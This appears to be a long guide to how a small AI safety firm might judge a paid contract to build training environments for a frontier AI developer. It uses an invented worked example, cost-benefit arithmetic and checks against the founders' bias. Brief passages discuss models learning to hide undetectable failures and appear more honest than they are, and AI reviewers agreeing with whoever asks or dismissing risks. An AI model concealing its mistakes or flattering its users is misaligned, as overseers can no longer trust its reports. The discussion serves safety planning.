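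A formal model supports doing the work early. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, in a scenario with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving a constant extra share of computing power from customers to safety research lowers that chance to 57.7%. Moving more at the start and less later lowers it to 51.0% with the same total loss to customers, because what researchers learn early reduces the danger in every later period. But researchers will have more advanced models to study later, so the table's range goes above 1.

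### A range instead of a point

The founders' −0.8 is an average of two quite different outcomes. If they keep the promise, the net gain is +2.4. If they break it completely, the firm has lost most of its 12 researcher-years for nothing, and the net gain is −10.4. Making the promise harder to break could therefore help a lot, since raising the chance of keeping it from 75% to 95% would add 2.6 researcher-years.

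The founders can vary all four uncertain inputs together by giving each a low, middle and high value from the table and calculating all 81 combinations. The results range from −15.6 to +11.3, and 27 are positive. The average is −2.6, worse than the founders' own figure, mainly because the harm could be much further above their guess than below it.

These 81 combinations aren't equally likely, so the fact that a third are positive doesn't mean the contract has a one in three chance of helping. But they do show that calling the first result "slightly negative" was far too confident. In an honest memo, the founders would say that the firm might lose most of a year's research or gain half a year's by taking the contract, and that they don't know which.

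### Comparing the contract with the alternatives

A contract that looks acceptable by itself may still be worse than the firm's other options. The founders have at least three, and the figures for these are also invented.

A contract a third of the size on the same terms would lose a third as much, so a smaller contract needs better terms. Suppose the firm lends two researchers for two years, earns $2.4 million, and builds only environments that train models to report their own failures. The founders estimate transfer at 0.5 and harm at 0.5 researcher-years. They should be suspicious of the transfer estimate, because almost any environment that makes a model more reliable can pass for safety work.

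They could also apply for a $2 million grant. The application would take half a researcher-year and have a 40% chance of success. The money would arrive soon enough that the work it funded would be worth 0.9 times as much as the same work done now. The last alternative is to refuse the contract and carry on.

| Option | Work the money buys | Transfer | Work given up | Harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
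| Full contract | 9.6 | 3.6 | 12 | 2 | −0.8 |
| Smaller contract | 2.9 | 2.0 | 4 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| Grant application | 1.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | +1.3 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Refusal scores zero because it is the baseline, which assumes the firm would survive without the contract. If refusing left a 10% chance that the firm would run out of money and lose a year's work by all 20 researchers, refusal would score −2, and even the full contract would score higher if it removed that danger. Founders can easily exaggerate the danger, so they should show the board the bank balance and the month the money would run out.

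The grant has the highest estimate, but the founders should expect the result to fall somewhat short of it. Coverage Critic (2019) describes the "optimizer's curse", which the decision theorists James Smith and Robert Winkler formally identified in 2006. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate was too high, even if the estimates were unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth nothing, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 3 researcher-years. The best-looking option will show a gain of about 2.5 researcher-years on average. The grant's lead of 0.9 over the smaller contract is therefore very weak evidence that it is better. A stronger reason to prefer the grant is that it risks only half a researcher-year and makes nobody's models more capable.

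### Better terms, or a bigger sacrifice?

Founders who get a negative answer can improve the deal in two ways that are easy to confuse. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a June 2026 Redwood Research essay by Buck Shlegeris, separates them for AI developers. In this model, a developer gives up some usefulness, such as speed or revenue, to get safety. Better safety techniques provide more safety for each unit of usefulness given up. A bigger safety budget means the developer is willing to give up more usefulness.

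Our founders could improve the trade by lending fewer researchers. One seller told Barber and Denain that writing training tasks depends more on subject knowledge and prompting skill than on machine learning expertise. So the firm could hire two outsiders for $800,000 over the two years and keep two of its six researchers on safety work. The net gain would rise from −0.8 to +1.0. The money the founders can spend freely would fall by only $160,000, because the other 80% of the cost would come out of the share promised to safety.

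Or the founders could promise 90% of the profit instead of 80%, which would raise the net gain to +0.4 and cost them $800,000 of the money they control. They could do both, but they should look for the cheaper improvement first. A board should notice if they are keen on clever arrangements but never offer to give up more of the profit.

The model also shows that a developer will spend more on safety as it becomes more powerful if it cares about the same risks as you do and extra capability is worth less and less to it. Redwood Research adds that the effect is weaker in practice because advances spread to competitors.

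This reasoning fails when the developer spends on safety mainly to satisfy employees, regulators or the public, because it will then choose whatever satisfies them, even if that does little for safety. Likewise, if our founders' firm spends the 80% on reports that reassure investors, the formula would still count it as 9.6 researcher-years of safety work.

### False precision

Many people distrust this sort of arithmetic, with good reason. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has made many such estimates, and its *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) warns that one badly estimated or missing input can ruin a long calculation. It adds that these mistakes tend to make an unusual plan look better than it is, partly because people forget steps that could fail. The founders' formula has at least one such gap. It assumes all six researchers go back to safety work after two years, though some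 may prefer their new jobs or leave for a specialist vendor. If two didn't return and the firm took a year to replace them, it would lose another 2 researcher-years.

A commenter on *A note about differential technological development*, an essay on research that advances both safety and capability, argues that people can reach any conclusion about such research because most of the ways it might help haven't happened yet. Motivated reasoning will then lead them to the conclusion that favours their own work. The +2.7 above is one such conclusion.

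One remedy is to let a rough estimate change the board's mind only a little. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) recommends averaging the estimate with what one would have expected beforehand, and giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. If both follow a bell curve, the weight on the new estimate is

prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance).

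Suppose the board thinks that contracts like this one have an average net gain of −2 researcher-years, with a standard deviation of 3, and that the error in the founders' estimate has a standard deviation of 6. The weight on the founders' estimate is then 9 ÷ (9 + 36) = 0.2. If the founders report +2.7, the board should conclude 0.2 × 2.7 + 0.8 × (−2) ≈ −1.1. The founders' optimistic estimate raises the board's by less than one researcher-year. However, the board also has to guess the −2, because nobody keeps a record of how such contracts turned out.

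HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found that government officials still overemphasise the ratio of benefits to costs, and said that the Treasury's guidance doesn't endorse arbitrary thresholds for that ratio. Likewise, our founders shouldn't make it a rule to sign whenever the net gain is above zero.

But founders who skip the calculation and say the contract will be "better in the long run" are still assuming that they will keep their promise and that the work will transfer, and nobody can see how much they are assuming. GiveWell values explicit calculations because they make assumptions visible, but it prefers to make the final decision by weighing several perspectives, with less weight on the shakier ones. For our firm, these might include the estimate, what happened to similar firms, and the opinion of an experienced outsider with nothing to gain. If only the estimate favours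 the contract, the board should probably refuse it.

### Harm that doesn't convert into researcher-years

The 2 researcher-years of harm are the hardest figure to defend. A catastrophe would kill people, and subtracting deaths from a research budget seems like a category mistake. The founders can partly avoid the problem by leaving harm out of the calculation and asking how large it would have to be to change the result. Sunstein's *Nonquantifiable* (2013) describes how US agencies do this when they can't put a value on a benefit. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) adapts Sunstein's example of a project that has benefits of $60 million and costs of $55 million but would kill a thousand sea otters. Someone who values an otter at more than $5,000 should oppose the project.

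Leaving harm out of the calculation, the contract yields a net gain of 1.2 researcher-years. The board can ask whether it would help make a frontier model more capable in return for 1.2 extra researcher-years of safety work. Some members will find that question easier than putting a number on the harm, and some will say no at once.

Another approach is to express the harm as lost time. Suppose 1,000 people do safety research worldwide. If the contract brings dangerous AI forward by a day, they lose 1,000 days of work, or about 2.7 researcher-years. The contract would therefore reach the break-even harm of 1.2 researcher-years if it brought dangerous AI forward by about ten and a half hours.

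A debate under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay on training models with human ratings, offers a way to estimate how far one contract could bring advanced AI forward. One participant estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Another was willing to accept that figure, which they put at 2% to 5% of all investment, and guessed that an increase of that size might bring advanced AI forward by one to two weeks. At that rate, a $10 million contract would bring it forward by 10 to 20 minutes. To bring it forward by ten and a half hours, the contract would have to speed up AI 30 to 60 times as much as average spending of the same size.

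That makes the founders' figure of 2 researcher-years look too high, but it doesn't make the harm negligible. Barber and Denain say that good training tasks are a key bottleneck, and that developers without them waste much of the computing power they spend on training. Six experienced researchers working on that bottleneck could well contribute far more than average, though 30 times more is a lot. The founders may never find out how much difference their work made, because the vendors Barber and Denain interviewed often couldn't see how customers used their environments.

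Lost time also differs from lost labour. *A note about differential technological development* argues that some research has to happen in sequence because each idea depends on the one before, so adding people doesn't speed it up. In its toy example, dangerous AI is 26 years away and the sequential research takes 25. Bringing the danger forward by two years is then fatal, even if doing so adds 900 years of research that people can do in parallel. If safety research is limited mainly by sequential time, the formula is wrong in principle, because it lets hired labour make up for lost time. Someone who believes this should refuse contracts that noticeably speed up AI, without using the formula.

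### When a fixed limit is better

The firm could set a fixed limit, such as never lending more than three researchers to paid capability work, or never building environments that teach hacking, whatever the price. Such a rule will sometimes be wrong. Across the 81 combinations, a firm that always refused the full contract would miss an average gain of 4.0 researcher-years in the third of cases where the contract helped, and avoid an average loss of 5.9 researcher-years in the other two thirds.

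The case for a limit is strong when different reasonable inputs give different answers and the people choosing the inputs want the money. It is stronger still when a mistake is hard to reverse, such as giving a developer a capability that no one can take back. A calculation is better when the firm can measure the important inputs, try the work on a small scale and stop if it goes badly.

Careful modelling by someone with no commercial interest doesn't always give a stable answer either. Gan asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. In the base case, some should come from capability research if that research uses more than 64% of the developer's computing power. Between 42% and 64%, the answer depends on whether customers could later use the computing power that capability research no longer needs. Published estimates put research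 and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, so the recommendation could change in a year.

Gan also calculates how much risk a regulator would add by fixing the division of computing power before knowing how well safety research works. In ten of the model's thirteen scenarios, the chance of catastrophe was at most 0.28 percentage points higher than under the best fixed division chosen with that knowledge. The other three were the scenarios where safety research also makes AI more capable, and there the increase could be several points. This suggests that our founders can set a limit that works quite well without knowing precisely how productive their safety research is, though it is worth finding out first whether that research speeds up capabilities.

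A limit also has to apply to something people can check. Redwood Research points out that a legal cap on the yearly risk of an AI takeover would in theory be ideal, since each developer would look for the most efficient way to stay below it. But Shlegeris expects the real risk to be around 10% or 20% a year, far above anything a regulator would knowingly allow. He therefore expects that developers who passed such a test would have used inaccurate risk assessments. A rule against contracts whose "net safety effect" is negative would have the same problem, because the founders would be estimating that effect themselves. A limit on how many researchers work for the developer would be easier to check, because anyone at the firm can count them.

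## Checks to run before deciding

The founders want the money and made the estimate themselves, so the next step is to check it. Five checks are worth running, and the order matters. The first is to keep the price from the people who judge safety, because they can't forget it once they've heard it. The last is to bring in a critic, because this takes the most time and is unnecessary if the contract fails a quicker check.

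Promising each other to be objective probably won't protect the founders from this. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, review research in which teaching people about biases, telling them to be fair and paying them for accuracy all did little to reduce bias. In one study they cite, researchers offered students €100 for correctly predicting the ruling in a simulated criminal case, and the students' predictions still favoured the side they were playing.

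### Judge safety before seeing the price

Someone on the board picks two or three reviewers who don't know what the contract would earn. The reviewers read a description of the work, including what the environments would train a model to do, how many researchers would build them and for how long. They write down their estimates of transfer and of the harm from added capability before they learn the price. Without the price, they can't judge how much safety work the profit would pay for, so someone else adds that estimate afterwards.

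The best evidence for this check comes from *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023), which reports four online experiments with 9,323 people acting as advisers. Each adviser recommended one of two products to a client who knew nothing about either. Both products were urns of five balls, with each ball worth either $2 or nothing. Product A had three $2 balls, so it paid $1.20 on average. Product B had either four $2 balls or two, depending on a coin toss the adviser couldn't see, so it paid either $1.60 or $0.80 on average.

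The adviser saw one ball drawn from B and learned which product carried a commission of $0.15. A worthless ball lowers B's expected payout to $1.00, so A is the better recommendation even if B carries the commission. A $2 ball raises it to $1.33, so B is better. Most clients (84%) followed the advice.

In one experiment, researchers randomly chose whether advisers first saw their commission or a ball that gave evidence about which product was better. When the two pointed to different products, 79% of those who saw the commission first recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62% of those who saw the ball first. The order made no significant difference when there was no conflict. Showing both on the same screen had much the same effect as showing the commission first, so a memo with the price and the safety case on one page probably loses the benefit of reading the safety case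 first.

In the main experiment, advisers could choose whether to see the commission or the ball first. When the choice was free, 55% of ordinary participants asked to see the commission first, as did 45% of people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law. The researchers then offered some advisers the chance to see the commission first for $0.05, a third of its value, and 41% paid. They offered others the chance to see the ball first for the same price, and 30% paid. Advisers who made more selfish choices in a separate task were more likely to want the commission first. Of the professionals who wanted to see the ball first, about half said they were trying to limit their own bias.

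Advisers got the order they asked for 75% of the time, which let the researchers separate the effect of the order from the kind of person who chose it. Among advisers who faced a conflict and got their choice, those who asked to see the commission first were 19 to 20 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them. There was no such gap among advisers who didn't get their choice. Advisers who wanted to see the commission first but had to look at the ball first gave self-serving advice about 10 percentage points less often than those who got the order they wanted.

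The firm should therefore make this check compulsory, since the people who would turn it down may be the ones who need it most. The founders also shouldn't control who learns what, and when. In another experiment, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia let third parties choose the order in which an adviser received information. Third parties who were paid when the client got good advice were more likely to show the ball first than those who were paid when the adviser recommended the product with the commission.

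Multiplying the stakes by 10 or by 100 did not significantly change the effect of the order, but those groups had only 275 and 110 advisers, and even the largest commission was about $15. A more serious limitation is that 62% of advisers gave self-serving advice even when they saw the ball first. They had judged the ball only in their heads and learned about the commission before making a recommendation. Reviewers who have handed in a written estimate would have to explain any later change, so they might be more likely to stick to their estimate, though the experiments didn't test this.

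Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) ran a similar experiment in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, where pairs of participants negotiated a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a car driver after an accident. Autor (2006) describes the procedure in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, guessed what the judge had awarded, and had 30 minutes to settle while legal fees mounted. Some participants learned which side they were on before reading, and others only after making their guess.

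Pairs who knew their sides from the start settled less often. The researchers had expected this because it is easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making one. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found a difference in the same direction. They called the replication a success, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect. The case for this check therefore rests mainly on the much larger experiments with advisers.

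In a firm of 20 people, reviewers will probably learn the contract's price. They may hear it over lunch, or guess that a contract for six researchers over two years must be worth millions. At least one reviewer should come from outside the firm. The board can also mix the contract with proposals that would earn nothing, such as an ordinary research project, put them all in a common format, and remove the authors' names. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) recommends the last two steps when a company screens new product ideas.

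A founder who briefs the reviewers can influence them without mentioning money. Autor describes a 2003 experiment by Saul Kassin and two colleagues in which volunteers interrogated suspects about a mock theft. The researchers told some interrogators that most suspects were guilty and others that most were innocent. Other people then listened to recordings and judged 40% of suspects guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt and 30% when the interrogator had expected innocence. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. The reviewers should get their briefing in writing from someone who has no view on the contract.

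With three reviewers taking two days each, this check costs six working days.

### Fix the criteria before seeing the options

The reviewers should agree on what would make a contract acceptable before they open the description. Otherwise they may describe the contract accurately but change their standard for a good one.

In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess applicants for the job of police chief, some streetwise and others well educated. Participants saw the men and women as having similar strengths, but they decided that the job required whichever strength a male applicant had. When participants committed to criteria before learning the applicants' gender, the discrimination disappeared.

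Founders can change their reasons to suit each contract. They can justify one that teaches the team a lot but earns little by saying that skills matter most, then justify another that earns a lot but teaches nothing by saying that the field is short of money. Each statement is reasonable, and a founder who makes both in the same year may not notice the contradiction.

For our firm, the reviewers might write down three conditions:

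- The contract takes no more than three researchers.
- It doesn't train models in hacking or in AI research.
- The reviewers can name something that the research team would reuse within six months.

Anyone can check whether a contract meets these conditions. A condition such as "the contract must advance our mission" would be useless, because almost any contract can meet it.

Writing the criteria takes the reviewers half a day, and most of them can be reused for the next contract. Reviewers who can guess that the firm is about to be offered work on training environments may write criteria that suit such work, so the best time to write them is when no offer is expected. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants were judging strangers for an imaginary job, and nobody seems to have tested whether criteria written in advance still work when a company's own income depends on them.

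Sometimes an offer shows that a criterion was wrong. For example, the reviewers might ban all work on hacking and then receive an offer to train models to repair software flaws. They should be free to change the criterion, but should record the change and apply the new criterion to contracts the firm has already refused. If it would have allowed two of the contracts refused last year, the founders should either contact those customers again or explain why the new offer is different.

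### Argue the opposite

The founders, who do know the price, now write down the best reasons to think that the contract will make AI less safe.

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) tested ways to reduce bias in how people with strong views about capital punishment judge evidence. Participants read about two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Without special instructions, people tend to find the study they agree with more convincing and come away with more extreme views. Participants avoided this when they were asked to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had reached the opposite result, but not when they were asked to be fair and impartial.

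*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested a simpler instruction on 98 business students, who negotiated the motorcycle case in pairs for points towards their grades. Of the 49 pairs, 23 read that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then listed the weaknesses in theirs. Only 1 of these pairs failed to settle (4%), compared with 9 of the other 26 (35%). The average gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award fell from about $21,800 to $4,700. Writing the list seems to have made the difference, because telling people about the bias had changed nothing in the researchers' earlier work. Those people expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

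Later results were less encouraging. Stark and Milyavsky gave a similar instruction to half of 468 law students playing lawyers in an injury case. The instruction reduced bias in their predictions of what a judge would award, but not in their views of a fair settlement. Stark and Milyavsky also report that the method failed when other researchers tried it on practising lawyers with real cases. Those researchers suspected that people with more invested in the outcome are harder to influence.

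Founders have a lot invested, so the board shouldn't expect anything like the fall from 35% to 4%. The exercise is more likely to improve the founders' answers to factual questions, such as whether the six researchers will return to safety work, than their judgement of whether the trade is acceptable. It is still worth doing because it takes each founder only about half a day.

Listing weaknesses fails when the founders choose harmless ones, such as "We may be too ambitious", which doesn't threaten any contract. To prevent this, they should tie each weakness to a figure in their estimate and change that figure. If they write that the developer may not let them publish what they learn, they should lower their figure for transfer and recalculate the net gain. They should also write their lists separately before discussing them, and invite anonymous lists from the staff. De Freitas and colleagues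 point out that people hold back ideas when they expect others to judge them, especially when senior colleagues are in the room.

### Reverse the case

A reversal test keeps the argument the same and changes who benefits from it. The instruction that worked in the capital punishment experiment was to imagine a study with the same methods but a different result, which is close to a reversal test. Its success is some evidence that reversals help, but nobody seems to have tested them on business decisions.

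The founders can ask whether they would accept their argument from a competitor. Suppose a rival safety firm announced that it would lend a third of its researchers to an AI developer and spend 80% of the profit on safety. If the founders' first thought is that the rival will never keep that promise, they should ask why the board should believe their own.

Failing this test proves that the founders are relying on something besides the written argument, such as a belief that they are more trustworthy than their rivals. That belief may be true, so failing doesn't prove that the contract is bad or even that the founders are biased. If they have kept a promise like this for three years and the rival has broken one, they are right to treat the two cases differently. They should add the missing belief to the memo so the board can check it.

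Passing the test proves even less, because the founders may be just as lenient towards every firm in their trade, including the rival. They also know what the test is for, so they can give the consistent answer without meaning it. The board can improve the test by giving the memo to several outsiders and showing half of them the firm's name and half a rival's. With so few readers, though, only a very large difference between the two groups would mean much.

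The founders can also test any argument that doesn't depend on money by asking whether they would sign the contract if it earned nothing. If they say the main benefit is what the researchers will learn, they should be willing to do the work for free. But on their own figures, the firm would lose 10.4 researcher-years of safety work if the contract made no profit. They clearly wouldn't sign it on those terms, so they should stop giving skills as the main reason.

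If founders argue that the profit will pay for safety research, their refusal to work for free isn't evidence against that argument. Even an unbiased founder would refuse, because there would be no profit to spend on the research. A fairer test keeps the safety money and removes the founders' own gain. Would they still lend the six researchers if the whole profit went to another organisation that would do equally good safety research with it? If not, they want the firm to grow, or need it to survive, and they should give that as their reason.

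Both reversals together take an hour or two.

### Give a critic time and access

A contract that has passed the earlier checks should go to a critic, whose job is to find the strongest reason not to sign. In our firm, the critic might get ten working days, permission to question the developer's engineers, and copies of the draft contract, the founders' estimate and the reviewers' notes. The critic should also see earlier drafts of the founders' memo, including the arguments the founders dropped.

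The critic shouldn't be someone who helped sell the deal. Moore and colleagues suggest that people who have argued for something recall their own arguments more easily when they later have to judge it. An engineer who spent a month persuading the developer to hire the firm will readily remember the reasons the work is valuable.

Critics also come to believe the side they argue. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had 391 law students argue a real insider trading case in class, in groups of three. One student represented the government, one the defendant, and one played the judge. They then predicted who would win in the Supreme Court. More than half of those who argued for the government predicted it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who argued against it. The students who played the judge were in between.

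In most of the classes, the students had known their roles for 40 minutes or less. Before some of them made their predictions, Spamann reminded them that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers, but this had no detectable effect. Women and men showed about the same amount of bias and were equally confident in their predictions.

The board should use the critic's objections but give little weight to the critic's view on whether to sign. After two weeks of looking for problems, even a fair-minded critic will probably oppose the contract. If the board wants the critic's opinion, it should ask for it in writing before assigning the role. The final judgement should come from people who have argued for neither side.

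The minutes should record the strongest objection in the critic's own words, with the founders' reply next to it. If the founders summarise the objection themselves, they may record a version that is easier to answer. A written record also makes it harder for them to say later that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

This check probably fails most often because nobody acts on what the critic finds. A critic who reports to the founders, or who gets the documents the day before the vote, makes the decision look scrutinised but has little chance of changing it. The board can prevent some of this by choosing the critic itself and refusing to vote until it has read the founders' reply to the critic. It should also notice if the critic never changes anything, because if five contracts in a row go through without a new term, the firm is either very good at choosing contracts or ignoring its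 critics.

### AI models as reviewers

An AI model can read the contract and every draft of the memo in minutes, and it has no past decisions to defend. De Freitas and colleagues make the second point about companies interpreting the response to a product they have launched. A model will report a pattern of complaints about a manager's favourite feature as readily as a pattern of praise.

Models are especially useful for blind judgements and reversals. A founder can't forget the price, but a new session with a model starts without it unless it appears in the documents. The firm can give the memo to a model 50 times under its own name and 50 times under a rival's, then compare the answers. It could never run this experiment on its own board. The results would show whether the name changes the model's judgement, but not whether it changes the founders'.

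Models have biases of their own. De Freitas and colleagues think models probably tend to agree with whoever is asking, and So found that an instruction to pursue profit made several models more likely to dismiss a risk. Someone other than a founder should therefore write the prompt, and it shouldn't reveal which answer the firm wants. Asking the same model again in a new session doesn't produce an independent opinion, because its training is the same. The firm also shouldn't consult a model made by the developer offering the contract, because that developer has an interest in the answer.

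The founders can also misuse a good review. Suppose a model writes that transfer is plausible for the tools that record what an agent does, but unlikely for detecting deception, the firm's main concern. The founders' memo then reports only that an independent AI review found transfer "plausible". A careful human reviewer would probably complain about being misquoted, but the model won't see the memo. De Freitas and colleagues warn that a model's fluent summaries are easy to quote selectively, and that because they sound authoritative, they may make motivated reasoning easier to disguise.

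The board should receive the model's whole review, the prompt and every other run, including those that recommended against the contract. Otherwise the founders could rerun the model until they got an answer that suited them. Board members should also write down their own view before they read the model's, because De Freitas and colleagues report that people check a recommendation less carefully when a model supplies reasons for it.

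De Freitas and colleagues knew of no study that had directly tested whether AI reviews make companies more honest with themselves or just better at rationalising. Until someone tests this, a model is better used to help a human critic than to replace one.

### The checks applied to the firm's contract

The founders' memo uses the hopeful figures that gave the full contract a net gain of 2.7 researcher-years. The board can also choose the smaller contract, for environments that train models to report their own failures, which has a net gain of 0.4. The firm and all the results in the table are invented.

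| Check | Full contract | Smaller contract |
|---|---|---|
| Safety judged without the price | Reviewers put transfer at 0.15 and harm at 3, so the net gain falls from +2.7 to −0.4 | Reviewers put transfer at 0.6 and harm at 0.5, so the net gain rises from +0.4 to +0.8 |
| Criteria fixed beforehand | It takes six researchers, and the limit is three | It meets all three conditions |
| Arguing the opposite | Two researchers may not return, which lowers the net gain to −2.4 | There is a 30% chance that one researcher leaves, which lowers it to +0.5 |
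| Reversal | The founders wouldn't trust a rival to keep the same promise, and have no record of keeping one | They would accept it from a rival that published its results, so they agree to publish theirs |
| Critic | The board doesn't appoint one | The critic finds a serious flaw, and the developer agrees to a change |

After the reviewers report, the founders ask the board to raise the limit to six researchers. A board member points out that the firm turned down a contract for four researchers last year, and asks whether the founders want to reopen that one too. They don't, and the only reason they can give for making an exception for this contract is that it pays more, so the board refuses their request.

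The smaller contract did better in review than the founders had predicted. Two of the reviewers had spent months trying to collect examples of models hiding their mistakes, and they saw that the contract would provide thousands. The reviewer from outside the firm, who had no use for the examples, gave a similar estimate. This is good evidence for the contract, because the reviewers, who didn't know the price, were more hopeful than the founders, who wanted the money.

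The critic then finds that the environments would reward a model only for reporting failures that software can detect. A model might learn to report those and hide the rest, which would make it look more honest than it is. The founders have no good answer, so they go back to the developer. The developer agrees to leave a fifth of the failure types out of training so that the firm can test whether the model reports those too. It also agrees to let the firm publish the result.

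The board signs the contract. A net gain of half a researcher-year would be too small and uncertain to justify signing on its own, but the other checks also favour the contract, and the new test would be worth having even if the result were bad. The decision meets the definition of a justified one because different evidence would have changed it. If the reviewers had put transfer at 0.3, the estimate would have been a net loss of 0.7 researcher-years, and the board would have refused.

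The five checks on the smaller contract took about 19 working days in total, or less than a tenth of a researcher-year. The minutes record the critic's objection, the developer's concession and the reviewers' estimate of 0.6 for transfer. The firm can later compare that estimate with what its researchers reuse.

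## Checks to run after deciding, and who should run them

Two of the firm's 20 researchers now build environments for the developer, and the board has the reasons for this on file. If nobody rereads them, the founders can replace any reason that fails with a new one. The board can hold the founders to their original reasons with dated forecasts, a ledger of the promised money and staff, and a limit that ends the contract if crossed. It should write all three in the week it signs the contract, before anyone knows the results.

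### A forecast for each link

Each step in the founders' argument needs a forecast that could turn out wrong. "The contract will make AI safer" doesn't qualify, because nobody could show it was wrong. AI companies have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are rushing to "verify" and "audit" companies that don't make structured, testable claims about safety.

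Our firm's forecasts might look like this, counting from the day it signed:

| Step in the argument | Forecast | Due | Founders' probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The examples of models hiding mistakes are useful | The research team has used them in an experiment of its own | Month 6 | 85% |
| Enough of the work transfers | Reused material has saved the research team at least one researcher-year | Month 12 | 60% |
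| The profit reaches safety work | $960,000 has paid for safety work that no customer buys | Month 12 | 75% |
| The training doesn't teach models to hide things | The trained model reports the failure types left out of training at least as often as before | Month 12 | 65% |
| The researchers come back | Both are doing safety work again | Month 25 | 70% |

If the five forecasts are independent, the chance that all of them come true is 17%, and the founders should expect one or two to fail. If the board treats a single failure as a disgrace, the founders will make only safe forecasts next time.

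The reviewers should choose the forecasts and the founders should supply the probabilities, since founders who do both will tend to pick easy forecasts. A useful forecast is one that would probably turn out wrong if the argument it tests were false. "The developer will renew" is not useful in this sense, because a renewal is little evidence about safety.

The figure of one researcher-year comes from the estimate the board approved. With the reviewers' other figures unchanged, the contract breaks even at a transfer of 0.48. Two researchers lent for a year would then save the research team 2 × 0.48, or about one researcher-year. To measure the actual saving, the head of research lists every dataset, tool and scoring method the team took from the contract, and estimates how long the team would have needed to make each one. Those estimates could easily be off by a third, but an empty list would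 be clear evidence that the contract hadn't saved the team time in this way.

### A ledger of money and people

The founders promised 80% of the $2.4 million profit to safety work. Half of that, $960,000, is due in the first of the two years, enough to pay for 2.4 researchers. The ledger compares that promise with what happened. These results are invented too.

| | Before the contract | Promised for year one | Actual in year one |
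|---|---|---|---|
| Profit spent on safety work | none | $960,000 | $600,000 |
| Researchers working for the developer | 0 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Researchers hired with the profit | 0 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| People doing safety work that no customer pays for | 20 | 20.4 | 19.2 |

A founder could truthfully tell donors that the contract put $600,000 into safety research in its first year, even though the firm has fewer people doing safety work than before it signed, because hiring was slow and colleagues kept stepping in to help the two on loan. The bottom row is therefore the most important one to track. It also shows when contract revenue merely replaces other funding, as when founders stop applying for grants because a contract pays the bills.

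The board has to settle the definitions on the first day, including what counts as safety work and how to count someone who splits their week between safety and other work. If OpenAI had kept a public ledger of this kind, people wouldn't still be arguing about whether its safety team received 20% of the company's computing power.

### A limit that reverses the decision

A reversal limit is a form of precommitment, a rule that an organisation sets before a tempting choice arrives, stating what it will do under a given condition. The board of our firm adopts these:

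- If reused material has saved the research team less than half a researcher-year by month 12, the firm gives the developer three months' notice.
- If the trained model hides more of the left-out failures than it did before training, the two researchers stop work at once and the firm publishes the result.
- Promised money that hasn't paid for safety work by month 12 goes to another safety organisation.

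The rule about unspent money would send $360,000 out of the firm after the first year. The founders would hate that, so they would probably hire faster. If the rule raised the chance of keeping the promise from 75% to 95%, the contract's net gain would rise from about 0.5 researcher-years to 1.2.

The minimum for transfer is half a researcher-year, though the contract breaks even at about one. Reuse starts slowly and the measurement is rough, so a minimum at the break-even point would end some good contracts by mistake. With the lower minimum, a contract just above it would continue and lose the firm about half a researcher-year in the second year.

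Some evidence suggests that limits like this work. People tend to put more money into a failing project if they chose it themselves. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) reports a laboratory experiment in which this tendency weakened when participants first set a minimum target and accepted that missing it would mean a change of policy. The participants had little to lose, and nobody seems to have tested such limits at AI companies.

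A limit only works if the firm can afford to obey it. The contract with the developer needs a clause that lets the firm leave on three months' notice without a penalty. The firm also needs $300,000 in reserve, which covers six months of pay for the 1.5 researchers it hired with the profit. Without that reserve, a board that crosses its limit in month 12 will have to choose between breaking its rule and dismissing staff, and it will probably break the rule.

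The founders may also conclude, a week before the review, that the limit was badly set, and they could be right. The board should let them argue for a change only until six months before the limit applies.

### Scoring past justifications

The founders have been justifying decisions for years in board papers, letters to investors and blog posts. Somebody can go through these, list every claim about the future that can now be checked, and note what happened.

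Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for "happened" and 0 for "didn't". An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it fails, so lower is better. But the score doesn't show the direction of the error. Founders who are always too pessimistic about commercial work can score as badly as those who are always too optimistic, but only the optimists give the board reason to suspect that revenue biased their forecasts. So each miss also needs a note of whether the forecast made the paid work look better for safety than it turned out to be.

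A single miss of that kind proves very little. Suppose the board thinks there is a 20% chance that the founders' judgement leans towards revenue. If it leans that way, 80% of their misses will favour the paid work, and if it doesn't, 50% will. One miss that favours the paid work raises the board's estimate from 20% to 29%. If the board instead sees eight misses, the estimate rises to 73% when seven favour the paid work and 91% when all eight do.

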